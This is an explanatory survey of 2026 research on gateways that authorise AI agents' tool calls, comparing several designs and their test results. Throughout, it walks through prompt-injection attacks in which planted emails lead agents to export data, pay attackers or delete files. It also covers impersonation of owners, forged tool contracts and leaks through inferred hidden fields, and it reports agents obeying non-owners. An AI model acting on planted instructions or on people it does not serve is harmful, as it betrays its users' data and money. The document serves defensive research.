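Two research designs from 2026 move the decision about each tool call from the agent to a gateway between the agent and its tools. aiAuthZ (July) ties each call to a message a user has signed. AgentCap (November) issues a short-lived token for one approved action.

Popular toolkits for building agents leave this check to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. These toolkits let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. The model that fills in a refund request therefore chooses the amount and the destination. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's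 payouts to an attacker's account.

### How aiAuthZ ties a call to a person

aiAuthZ treats the machine that runs the agent as untrusted. The gateway runs elsewhere and holds the users' keys and the rules, so a hijacked agent cannot read or change them. At enrolment, each user gets a secret key, and the gateway keeps a copy.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read the third-quarter report.

1. Ana's chat program adds the time and a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, to her message. It then signs all three with her key.
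2. The gateway checks the signature, the time and the nonce. If they pass, it records Ana as the session's active user and gives her message an identifier.
3. The agent runtime, the software that runs the model and sends its tool calls, asks the gateway to read the report. It authenticates with its own token and repeats the message identifier.
4. The gateway looks up the active user's role and checks whether that role may use the tool, whether the rules allow these arguments, and whether the agent has made too many calls.
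5. The gateway allows or denies the call before the tool does anything, and logs the decision.

The signature is an HMAC, a code that only someone with the key can practically compute. In outline, for a key *k*, a message *m*, a nonce *n* and a time *t*, it is

*σ* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, *m*, *n*, *t*).

The gateway computes the same value with its copy of the key and compares the two. The nonce lets the gateway recognise when someone has recorded Ana's signed request to delete some drafts and sent it again later. The gateway can eventually delete old nonces, because the time limit would make it reject those messages anyway. If a company runs several copies of the gateway, they must share their list of nonces, or one may accept a message that another has already received.

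The runtime has a separate token for requesting tool calls. Only Ana's key can sign her messages, so the agent can't use that token to write messages in her name.

Each user has one of four roles. The default rules let only owners use file, email and shell tools (a shell runs commands on the machine). Other rules can limit the arguments passed to a permitted tool, for example by listing the web addresses it may fetch.

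Because the gateway has a copy of Ana's key, it could also forge her signature. The company can use the gateway's log to confirm that Ana sent a message, but not to prove it to an outsider who distrusts the company. A signature made with a private key that only Ana holds would solve this, though it would take longer to compute and require more key management.

### An owner and a guest in one conversation

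Suppose Ana, an owner, and the outside contractor, a guest, both write to the assistant in the same conversation. The model has no reliable way to tell them apart. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models and found that the available interfaces had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into a single "user" role, with names in the text.

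In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that had email accounts, chat access and shell tools. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and in one case study someone impersonated an owner.

If the contractor writes "I am Ana", the aiAuthZ gateway still identifies the sender by the key. The invented timeline below shows how aiAuthZ's rule about the active user works.

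| Time | What happens | Active user | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana signs a request to summarise four reports, and the assistant reads the first | Ana | allow |
| 10:01 | The contractor signs a request to delete the third-quarter report, and the assistant tries to delete it | contractor | deny |
| 10:02 | The assistant tries to read the second report for Ana | contractor | deny |
| 10:03 | Ana signs "Please carry on", and the assistant reads the second report | Ana | allow |
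| 10:04 | The assistant tries the deletion again, because the contractor's request is still in the conversation | Ana | allow |

The denial at 10:01 is correct. The denial at 10:02 is safe, but it interrupts the summary Ana started, because she is no longer the active user. A guest could stop her work repeatedly just by writing messages.

The deletion at 10:04 is the serious failure. Ana did not ask for it, but the assistant is now responding to her message, so even an uncompromised runtime may attach that message's identifier to the call. Her signature proves that she wrote "Please carry on", but it does not prove that the deletion follows from that message.

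A dishonest runtime could cause this failure deliberately. It could hold back the contractor's request until Ana writes something, then send the call with her message's identifier. The log would record the deletion under her name. The runtime cannot invent a message from Ana, but while she remains the active user, it can attribute to her any call her role permits.

Scheduled work raises a similar problem. Shapira and colleagues' agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes, even if no one has sent a new message. Under the active-user rule, any tool call the agent then made would run with the permissions of whoever wrote last. Treating the agent as a separate principal with narrow permissions would be better for scheduled work.

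For deletions, a company could require Ana to sign the exact action and file instead of a general message. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested a gate of this kind, which accepts a protected action only with signatures that cover the action, the object and the time. A policy can require several people to sign. If *Q* stands for any group whose signatures would be enough, the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise is

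*κ* = min |*Q*|.

A policy might let Ana alone approve a deletion, or it might require approval from any two of three managers. When the proof was invalid, two of the tested models requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but the gate carried out none of these requests. In a separate check with one model, a false claim passed when the compromised signers satisfied the policy.

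### How the developer tested aiAuthZ

All results for aiAuthZ come from its developer's own tests. The largest test used 15 models and eight attack scenarios adapted from Shapira and colleagues' study. The developer ran each scenario five times per model and counted an attempt if the model requested the dangerous tool at least once.

The models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused half. One model completed only four scenarios, which left 116 combinations of model and scenario. Models attempted the attack in 44 of these, and the gateway blocked all 44.

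This result is unsurprising, as the developer acknowledges, because the developer had set the caller's role to non-owner and the rules denied these tools to non-owners. The test does show that the gateway's decision is the same whichever model a company uses. It does not test whether the gateway can identify the caller, because the developer set the role in advance.

A comparison on nine of the original case studies gives better evidence about identity checks. The full design blocked all nine attacks. A version that checked arguments but not users blocked four, and one with delegation tokens but no argument rules blocked none. In the five cases that the argument-only version missed, the attacker impersonated an owner and used a tool that owners need. A gateway that cannot distinguish the attacker from the owner must allow the tool for both or deny it to both. The developer wrote the reduced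 versions and did not run the competing systems they resemble, so the comparison shows what each part of aiAuthZ contributes but not how well the competitors work.

The developer also used AgentDojo, a public test set in which agents carry out tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat application Slack while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. The developer ran only the banking tasks, with two models and 20 combinations of task and attack per condition. The comparison defence, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions.

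| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

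Both models resisted the attacks without help, so aiAuthZ could not improve the success rate. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient, which is why fewer tasks succeeded when there was no attack. The blocks in this test came from a list of known recipients, not from the signatures.

The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a model call. The 0.03 milliseconds excludes the network trip needed when the gateway runs on another machine, so the developer's comparison with a cloud service that takes 53 milliseconds overstates aiAuthZ's speed advantage. In a live test, the gateway ran on a separate virtual machine and refused a shell command after a non-owner had signed a message. The developer did not run a complete destructive attack because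 it could have caused real damage.

aiAuthZ controls only the calls that pass through it. If the runtime still has its own file tool, it can delete the report without asking the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep the tools' credentials on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it. The developer also warns that several permitted calls can combine into a harmful result that none of them would reveal alone.

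### How AgentCap approves one action

aiAuthZ decides mainly by who wrote the last message. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, concentrate on whether a proposed action fits the task and where its details came from. They assume that planted text may control what the model proposes, and they put the decision in a wrapper around the MCP tools.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay a supplier and gives the account number. The assistant opens the supplier's email, which contains a planted line with a different account number, and then requests a payment to that account. AgentCap makes four kinds of checks.

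- The agent must have a high enough trust score. The score falls when the agent behaves unusually, and under the default settings AgentCap isolates it after three anomalies.
- The request must match a rule that permits this action on this resource for the intent that the agent declares, such as paying an invoice.
- Sensitive arguments must have an acceptable origin, or provenance. The policy can label the email's text as untrusted and require the account number to come from trusted context, such as Ana's request.
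- The session's history must fit. The agent may first have to look up the invoice, and it may not hold two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading customer data and sending messages outside the company.

The payment fails the provenance check because the account number came only from the email. If the assistant uses Ana's number instead and the other checks pass, AgentCap issues a token for the payment.

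The history check has a simple form. Let *H* be the steps completed in the session, *P* the steps required before action *x*, and *K* the permissions the agent already holds. AgentCap requires

*P* ⊆ *H*, and no *y* in *K* such that the policy forbids *x* and *y* together.

The token then limits what the agent can do with the approval.

| The token fixes | Effect in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Action | the agent can make a payment but not change a password |
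| Resource | the agent can use only the payment system |
| Intent | the approval applies only to paying an invoice |
| Agent | another agent cannot use the token |
| Session | the agent cannot use the token in an unrelated session |
| Lifetime | the token expires, after 30 seconds in the example banking policy |
| Number of calls | the agent can pay once under that policy |

If the assistant passes the token's authority to a helper agent, the action and resource stay the same. The assistant can reduce the lifetime and the number of calls but not increase them.

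How well these checks work depends on the details of the policy. In Suresh and Gao's tests, the model chose the intent from a fixed list, so a hijacked model could choose whichever intent permits the call. The provenance check may also fail to stop an attack. If Ana asks for a figure from the third-quarter report and planted text leads the assistant to delete that report, the file name comes from her own request. To prevent the deletion, the policy would need another condition, such as Ana's confirmation before the assistant deletes any file.

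The token also identifies an agent and a session but has no field for the user. In a shared conversation, the result would depend on whose messages the company treats as trusted context. If it trusted everyone's messages, the contractor could supply the account number for a payment.

### How AgentCap performed against planted instructions

Suresh and Gao used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another public test set of planted instructions. The AgentDojo test had 949 attacked tasks. They ran each test once on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. Other researchers created the test sets, but Suresh and Gao wrote the policies and ran all the tests themselves.

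| Test set and model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

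Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the reductions were 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. InjecAgent does not itself measure task success (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025, *Indirect Prompt Injections*), so Suresh and Gao had to construct that part of the test from InjecAgent's user tasks and tool calls.

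The gateway can still let attacks through, despite the two zeros. Suresh and Gao used the same policies for both models, and some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded through gaps in those policies. In some cases the policy did not restrict an argument that the attacker chose. In others, the malicious value came from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran with the same gaps, but no attack on it succeeded through them. Other attacks on GPT-4o asked only for a misleading answer in text, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

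*Bounded Agents* (2026) separates a gateway's contribution from the model's. It inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the model were fully compromised. In the AgentDojo tests of aiAuthZ and AgentCap, the model itself had to make the malicious call, so the gateway's results looked better when the model resisted the planted text.

Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with *Progent* (2025), a system that checks calls against general rules and task-specific rules written by a language model. On AgentDojo, fewer attacks succeeded against AgentCap than against Progent with both models. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks without an attack and 74.88% under attack, while Progent completed 68.04% and 59.64%. Progent often blocked legitimate values that its generated rules did not cover.

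Part of AgentCap's advantage probably comes from its policies, which Suresh and Gao wrote by hand from the tool descriptions and the test tasks. They finished the policies before the tests and did not target particular attack texts. But a company rarely has a full list of its employees' future requests, while Progent writes rules for each new request as it arrives. The comparison therefore favours AgentCap on tasks that Suresh and Gao knew about in advance.

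A low attack success rate on these test sets is also easier to achieve than it seems. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached 0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o by having a language model remove suspicious instructions from tool results. They conclude that the attacks in such test sets are too weak and that some success measures are faulty. An attacker could still deceive their filter, whereas a gateway applies fixed rules, so a score of 0% on these tests cannot show which defence would withstand an attacker who studies it.

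Suresh and Gao tested individual checks in five scenarios they designed. In one, an agent with unrestricted access could make all three malicious calls, while AgentCap blocked them and completed the legitimate work. AgentCap also rejected nine attempts to expand a delegated token or use it in another session. These scenarios show that the software follows its rules, but they are too few and too closely matched to its design to show how well it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

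Issuing a token took a median of 0.067 milliseconds and checking one took 0.080. Together these are far below the ten-millisecond limit that Nwodo and Garg set for each decision, though a network trip would add time.

### Sessions as records

Both gateways use sessions, but they check more than whether a session exists. In aiAuthZ, the session records which user the gateway verified last. In AgentCap, it records the steps and permissions that affect the next decision. Either gateway can reject a call because of its tool or arguments, whereas a server with a shared approval would run it.

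Such records also create risks. aiAuthZ's session correctly records that Ana wrote last, but the gateway then attributes the next call to her. AgentCap's history is incomplete if an agent can move information between sessions. An assistant could save customer data in its memory in one session and email it in the next. The rule against combining the two permissions would not block the email, because the second session's history would contain only the email. Suresh and Gao list tracking data across memory and sessions as future work.

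Both gateways can keep such records without MCP's own sessions, but aiAuthZ's MCP interface still uses the old `initialize` message and would need changes.

The two designs make different mistakes on the same requests, assuming that aiAuthZ's rules let owners delete files.

| Request | aiAuthZ | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor asks for the report's deletion while he is the active user | denies it because of his role | may allow it if the company treats his message as trusted context |
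| Planted text leads Ana's assistant to delete the report she asked about | allows it unless a rule protects that file | may allow it unless the policy requires a further step |
| Planted text leads Ana's assistant to pay an unfamiliar account | denies it if the company lists permitted recipients | denies it if the policy requires the account number to come from trusted context |
| Planted text leads the assistant to give Ana a false revenue figure | has no call to check | has no call to check |

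A company could combine the two designs by having AgentCap accept a sensitive argument only from a message that the right user has signed. The payment token would then depend on the account number Ana signed, and the contractor's message and the supplier's email could not replace that number. Neither design includes this combination, and its security would still depend on someone writing the right rule for each sensitive argument.

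## Getting the right policy to the point of decision

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise this week's customer emails. One email contains a planted instruction to export the customer list to an outside address, and the assistant calls the company's export tool. Every identity check passes, and the assistant's token covers exports because Ana approved that access months ago to send customer data to the company's auditors every quarter.

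To refuse this call, the guard needs a rule that forbids it, such as "customer data may leave the company only after anonymisation". It also needs reliable facts, such as which task Ana set and whether anyone has anonymised the list. A company can put its rules in the model's input, attach them to each call or enforce them where the tool runs.

### Rules that disappear from the model's input

Many developers write an agent's rules into the text that the model receives. Before each step, software assembles this text from instructions, earlier messages, tool results and the current request. When space runs out, the software shortens or drops older material.

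In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) distinguishes three ways a rule can fail to reach the model intact. In eviction, the rule drops out completely. In weakening, a summary turns "export only after anonymisation" into something like "take care with customer data". In misbinding, the wording survives but applies to the wrong thing, such as a supplier list. An attacker can cause these failures without planting an instruction, because a long or repetitive email may be enough to crowd out the rule. Ordinary tool results can do the same by accident.

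To measure the effect, Santos-Grueiro used 1,672 recorded steps from customer-service agents built with AutoGen and 324 from OpenHands, an agent for programming tasks. He defined the pressure on the input as

*ρ* = length of the other text / space left for it after the rules.

When *ρ* exceeds 1, the text no longer fits. In the recordings, *ρ* never exceeded 0.044 for AutoGen or 0.113 for OpenHands, so these agents had ample room. He then simulated higher pressure, placing a rule either in a protected part of the input or among the ordinary messages. The table gives the share of steps at which the rule survived intact.

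| Software and how it shortens the input | Place of the rule | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 | *ρ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, limits total length | protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, limits total length | ordinary messages | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the start and end | ordinary messages | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| OpenHands, drops older messages | protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops older messages | ordinary messages | 100% | 0% | 0% |
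| OpenHands, summarises older messages | ordinary messages | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the summary kept a weaker version of the rule, which may be harder to notice than a missing rule. Two other settings kept every rule, but only by exceeding the limit.

A lost rule does not always lead to a harmful call. In a separate test with five models, Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials in which a dangerous tool was always available. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them, yet no model in any trial proposed a forbidden action. The tool descriptions still contained hints about the rule, which may have helped. If those 20 trials were independent, seeing no forbidden proposals would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The test varied the surrounding material without adding a planted instruction, so it does not cover Ana's case, in which the model has a reason to attempt the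 export.

### A reserved space and a check before the model runs

Santos-Grueiro combines his recommendations in a design called ControlCapsule. For Ana's request, it would work as follows.

1. The software labels every piece of text by its source. The company's rules come from a trusted registry. The email remains untrusted even if it contains the heading "system policy".
2. It collects every rule that might apply. It does not yet know which tool the model will choose, so it includes the rules for all the tools available for the request.
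3. It reserves space for these rules and checks that they all fit before it adds the emails. If they don't fit, it must stop, split the task or obtain more space. It may not shorten the rules.
4. It writes a manifest, a record that lists which rules apply, which ones the model received and a hash of each.
5. When the model proposes the export, a monitor outside the model compares the proposal with the stored rules. Nobody has anonymised the list, so the monitor refuses.

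The monitor would stop the export even if the rule were no longer in the model's input. The earlier steps are still useful, because an agent with the rules in its input can plan permitted work instead of attempting actions that the monitor will block. Some rules also require judgements that a monitor cannot make, such as whether a cleanup request applies to a particular record.

Another test shows why the third step matters. In 25 of 48 simulated cases, the applicable rules did not fit in the space reserved for them. Without the check, the software copied in as many rules as would fit and ran the model with an incomplete set in all 25. After Santos-Grueiro added the check, the software blocked the model from running in those cases.

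The compact version of ControlCapsule refused 27 cases because its formatting takes up some of the reserved space. The plain rules would have fitted in two of those cases. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims no measured advantage for the full design over copying the exact rules and checking that they fit. He also doesn't claim to know how often agents in real use lose their rules, since his recordings came from public test sets and never ran out of room.

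### Rules attached to each call

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, attach the policy to the call itself. Every agent and tool has its own key pair, and the caller signs each request. In outline, with a private key *k*, the signature is

*σ* = Sign(*k*, arguments ‖ policy identifier),

where ‖ joins the two pieces of text. The signature also covers the session and a sequence number, so the tool can reject an old request that somebody sends again. An enforcement point at the tool checks the signature, confirms that the policy identifier is the one the caller signed, and then applies the rules. Anyone who changes the recipient's address on the way, or substitutes a more lenient policy, makes the signature invalid.

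In Ana's case, the hijacked assistant signs the export itself, so the signature is valid and the rules have to stop the call. The assistant cannot avoid the rules by naming a lenient policy, because the enforcement point fetches the company's policies and the tool's own restrictions from a protected store and combines them with any policy the assistant names.

Rajagopalan and Rao designed a policy language, MAPL, for this combination. A policy has a set *A* of allowed actions and resources, a set *N* of forbidden ones, and constraints such as numerical limits. Two policies combine by intersection:

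*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ and *N* = *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂.

Both policies must allow an action. If their limits differ, the stricter one applies, and the caller must meet the requirements of both policies.

The invented example below shows the rules for Ana's quarterly task of sending customer data to the auditors. An attestation, in the last row, is a signed statement that a step has taken place.

| | Company | Finance team | Auditors' task | Combined |
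|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | read, export, email | read, export | read, export | read, export |
| Forbidden data | passwords | payroll | none | passwords, payroll |
| Most customers per export | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Required attestations | user logged in | anonymisation complete | none | both |

When Ana asks only for a summary of her emails, the task policy allows reading and nothing else. The combined set of actions is

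{read, export, email} ∩ {read, export} ∩ {read} = {read},

so the tool refuses the export that the hostile email prompted.

In MAPL, adding a policy cannot give an agent more access, because the allowed set can only shrink and the forbidden set can only grow. A team therefore cannot undo a company ban, and an agent that delegates a job cannot grant more access than it has. MAPL has no emergency overrides, so administrators create temporary groups whose access expires, for example after two hours.

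The guarantee holds only if every relevant policy is present, because under MAPL an absent policy adds no restriction. If the policy for Ana's summary failed to load, the combined set would be {read, export}, and only the missing anonymisation would stop the assistant from exporting the customer list. Software that enforces MAPL should therefore determine which policies a call requires and refuse the call if any is missing, as ControlCapsule does for the model's input.

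Inheritance saves a great deal of work in writing policies, though less than Rajagopalan and Rao's formula suggests. They say a company with *M* users and *N* resources needs only about log *M* + *N* policies, instead of *M* × *N* separate rules. But the logarithm gives the number of levels in an organisation, not the number of groups. A company of 10,000 people in teams of ten has four or five levels but 1,000 teams, each of which may need its own policy. Policies for individual tasks add to the total.

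### Proof that an earlier step took place

Ana's auditors may receive customer data only after it is anonymised. The export tool can't rely on the assistant to confirm this, because a planted line might trick the assistant into believing the list is already anonymised. With attestations, the procedure is as follows.

1. The assistant calls the anonymisation tool on the customer list.
2. The tool removes the names and signs a statement that it has finished.
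3. The system adds this attestation to the session's record.
4. The assistant calls the export tool, whose enforcement point looks for the attestation and checks its signature. If it is missing, the export does not run.

The assistant doesn't have the anonymisation tool's key, so it cannot write the attestation itself, but it might misuse a genuine one. The sample policies that Rajagopalan and Rao publish require attestations by name, such as `analysis_done`. If the export tool checked only for the name, a hijacked assistant could anonymise a short test file and then export the original customer list. To prevent this, the attestation should contain a hash of the anonymised file, and the export tool should check that the file it is about to send matches that hash. Even then, the attestation shows only that the tool ran on that file. An outsider might still be able to work out who the customers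 are if the anonymisation is poor.

The session's record needs protection too, because later decisions depend on it. In the scheme that Rajagopalan and Rao describe in *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), every new entry includes a hash of what came before:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ *σ* ‖ result),

where *σ* is the signature on the call that produced the result. If someone changes an earlier result, the later hashes no longer match. The hostile email passes this test, because it arrived as the true result of a permitted read.

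The same scheme also helps check whether a step fits what Ana wanted. Each instruction that the assistant derives from her request includes her original words, signed by her. A company can have a language model compare a proposed step with those words and report how far it departs from them. An export has little to do with a request for a summary, so the comparison might well catch it. But the model can be wrong, and an attacker can try to manipulate it, so the comparison can supplement the fixed rules but cannot replace them.

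### What perfect detection means here

Rajagopalan and Rao report that authenticated workflows stopped every attack in their 174 test cases and refused no legitimate call. They chose the attacks and wrote the policies, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which develops the system. The 174 cases are 11 attack patterns repeated with different agent toolkits and settings, so there are far fewer independent tests. The reported results do not include the number of legitimate calls, so the absence of false refusals is hard to interpret.

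One test recreated a published attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, in which planted text led an agent to look for login credentials and send them out. The policies blocked access to credential files and to unapproved outside addresses, so the attack failed whatever the model decided. This is good evidence that a suitable rule works once in place, but it doesn't indicate whether a company would have written the rule before learning of the attack.

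Verification adds little delay. Signing a call and checking the signature together take about 0.2 milliseconds, and the complete check of a local call takes less than one millisecond. An optional check by a language model takes 150 to 500 milliseconds.

By default, the enforcement code runs as a library inside the agent's application. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that an attacker who controls the application cannot corrupt this code. If that assumption fails, a tool with its own enforcement point still verifies the call.

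### Rules enforced outside the agent

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting that enforcement point entirely outside the agent, because with rules in a prompt, the same model has to read hostile text and enforce the rules against it. The paper also tests a system that keeps the two jobs separate. It calls this approach out-of-band enforcement, because the agent cannot read, change or bypass the rules. Its authors work for Redpanda, a data company that uses a fuller version of the system in production.

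In this design, a proxy stands between the agent and the service it calls. For example, Ana's assistant might query the customer database for everyone who complained this week.

1. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling. The agent cannot set this identity in its own request.
2. A connector, written for that database, translates the request into an action, a resource and named fields.
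3. The proxy applies the policy of the data's owner, which sets the most that any agent may do. The policy for this agent can only narrow it.
4. The proxy refuses the request, holds it for a person's decision or sends it on, perhaps after limiting the number of records.
5. When the database replies, the proxy removes records and fields that the assistant may not see, such as bank details.

The fifth step distinguishes this design from a gate that only approves calls, because a hijacked assistant cannot leak bank details that it never received. The design also handles missing rules more safely than MAPL, since the proxy refuses any call that the owner's policy does not explicitly permit and any call for which it cannot load a policy.

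Millstone and colleagues compared agents with no data-handling rules, agents with six rules in the prompt, and agents with the same six rules plus the proxy. They ran 3,621 trials in all, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 71 tasks in imitations of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. The first four rows below come from recorded data and actions, and a language model judged the last two.

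| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden action took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed the requested task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed allowed work without a leak or forbidden action | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

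Rules in the prompt made the agents reveal much less in their answers but barely changed what they read. The agents usually left the data they had seen out of their answers, but a hijacked agent could have sent it elsewhere through another tool. A second model that reviewed one agent's messages had the same weakness, because it acted only after the tools had run. Failures occurred in 58.6% of trials with the reviewer and in none with the proxy.

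The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% overstates the typical benefit, because some scenarios supplied many more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues weighted every scenario equally, the proxy reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). On 20 tasks in which another model played an attacker who adapted to each reply, failures occurred in 74.9% of runs with prompt rules alone and in 0.9% with the proxy.

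The share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the proxy should refuse or hold. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, so the study provides little evidence of how often such a proxy would obstruct ordinary work, which a company would most want to know before installing one.

Filtering cannot stop an agent from inferring hidden information, which is how the remaining leaks happened. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, the agent could not see the email field but could still search by it. It asked how many addresses contained certain words and learned from the counts that a particular person was in the data. Blocking all searches on hidden fields would prevent this kind of leak, but it would also disable legitimate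 rules that select records by those fields.

The proxy can enforce only what its connector describes, so no rule applies to a field that the connector leaves out. Millstone and colleagues wrote the connectors for their two imitation services, but a company with many MCP tools would find this harder. The researchers cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers described the structure of their output.

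### False descriptions of tools

A wrong description is a worse problem than a missing one. If an outside supplier describes a tool as an email summariser but its code exports customer data, a rule that allows summaries will let the call through.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, study this weakness in a gate they designed. The gate hides every tool that a task does not need, because even a fully hijacked agent cannot call a tool that the system does not offer it. Each tool has a contract that lists what it needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate uses these contracts to find the lowest-cost sequence of tools that leads to the user's goal, and shows the agent only the next one. A high-risk tool stays hidden until the agent has the required authorisation.

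With unaltered contracts, the gate's plan for Ana's summary has two steps, reading the emails and then summarising them, so the agent never sees the export tool. An attacker could change the export tool's contract to list no preconditions, a finished summary as its output and a low risk. The gate would then find a one-step plan and show the agent the export tool, and the agent would follow the planted email's instructions to use it.

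Iyer and Suresh Babu changed one part of the contract at a time for eight dangerous tools. Falsifying both the needs and the effects always exposed the tool, but falsifying only one never did. A false risk label alone succeeded in a quarter of the trials, as did removing the authorisation requirement. Elsewhere in the paper, both changes have a success rate of zero. The results probably differ because a label matters only if the dangerous tool is already part of the plan. The plan for Ana's auditors does include an export, so a company should protect the risk labels too, although Iyer and Suresh Babu rightly give priority to needs and effects.

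Their remedy, ContractGuard, checks the contracts before the gate uses them and checks the tools again after they run.

1. It accepts a contract only from a trusted signer. Otherwise it uses a trusted reference copy, or drops the tool if there is none.
2. It compares the needs, effects, risk and authorisation in a signed contract with the reference copy and restores any that differ.
3. After a tool runs, it discards any effect that the contract does not list. A tool therefore cannot grant the agent an authorisation for a later call without declaring it.

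To test this, Iyer and Suresh Babu tried all 256 combinations of changes in their model of an attack on each of the eight tools. With only the first check, or the first two, some combination succeeded against seven of the tools. The task could legitimately authorise the eighth. With all three checks, no combination succeeded. Six commercial and open models gave the same result on a smaller set of attacks. The exhaustive search also revealed that, in an earlier version of ContractGuard, an attacker with a trusted signature could delete the authorisation requirement. Finding this flaw is a better argument for the method than the lack of successful attacks in the final test, which covers only the attacks in the model.

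The test took place in a simulation where a tool's effects are only entries in a list. In a real company, the third check could stop an export tool from unlocking further calls, but only after the customer list had left. ContractGuard also depends entirely on the reference copy. An attacker who replaces that copy defeats all three checks, and the checks won't catch an honest mistake in it. Someone at the company therefore has to find out what a tool does before signing its contract. A sandbox that blocks unknown addresses is a sensible precaution in case they get it wrong.

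### Permitted calls that the user did not want

Suppose all of this works. The rules are complete, the tool descriptions are true, and the proxy enforces the combined policy. Let *A* now be the set of calls that the combined rules allow, and let *W* be the set of calls that the user wants. Two kinds of error remain:

- *A* \ *W*, the calls that the rules allow but the user does not want, and
- *W* \ *A*, the calls that the user wants but the rules refuse.

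Each added restriction shrinks *A* or leaves it unchanged, so the guard may let through fewer unwanted calls but also refuse more wanted ones. A ban on all exports would defeat the hostile email but also stop Ana from sending the auditors their data. Task-specific rules are the most useful because they can block many unwanted calls while refusing few that Ana needs.

The table applies the example rules to a hijacked assistant.

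| What the assistant tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Export the customer list while summarising emails | the task policy, which allows only reading |
| Send the auditors the list with names | the required attestation |
| Send the anonymised list to a stranger | a rule that fixes the recipient, if someone has written one |
| Send the auditors last year's list, also anonymised | a rule that fixes the period, if someone has written one |
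| Send the auditors the correct list before Ana has finished checking it | nothing |
| Leave a serious complaint out of the summary | nothing |

A company can deal with the third and fourth attempts by adding conditions on the arguments, or by requiring the arguments to come from a trusted source, as AgentCap does. The fifth satisfies every rule a company is likely to write, because the user, agent, action, file and recipient are all correct. Only Ana knows that the list isn't ready, and the consent she gave months ago contains nothing about this export. The omitted complaint, like a false revenue figure, involves no tool call that the company could check.

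Ana's confirmation of the exact file and recipient is the remaining safeguard for exports and other irreversible actions. People approve frequent requests by reflex, so Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises.
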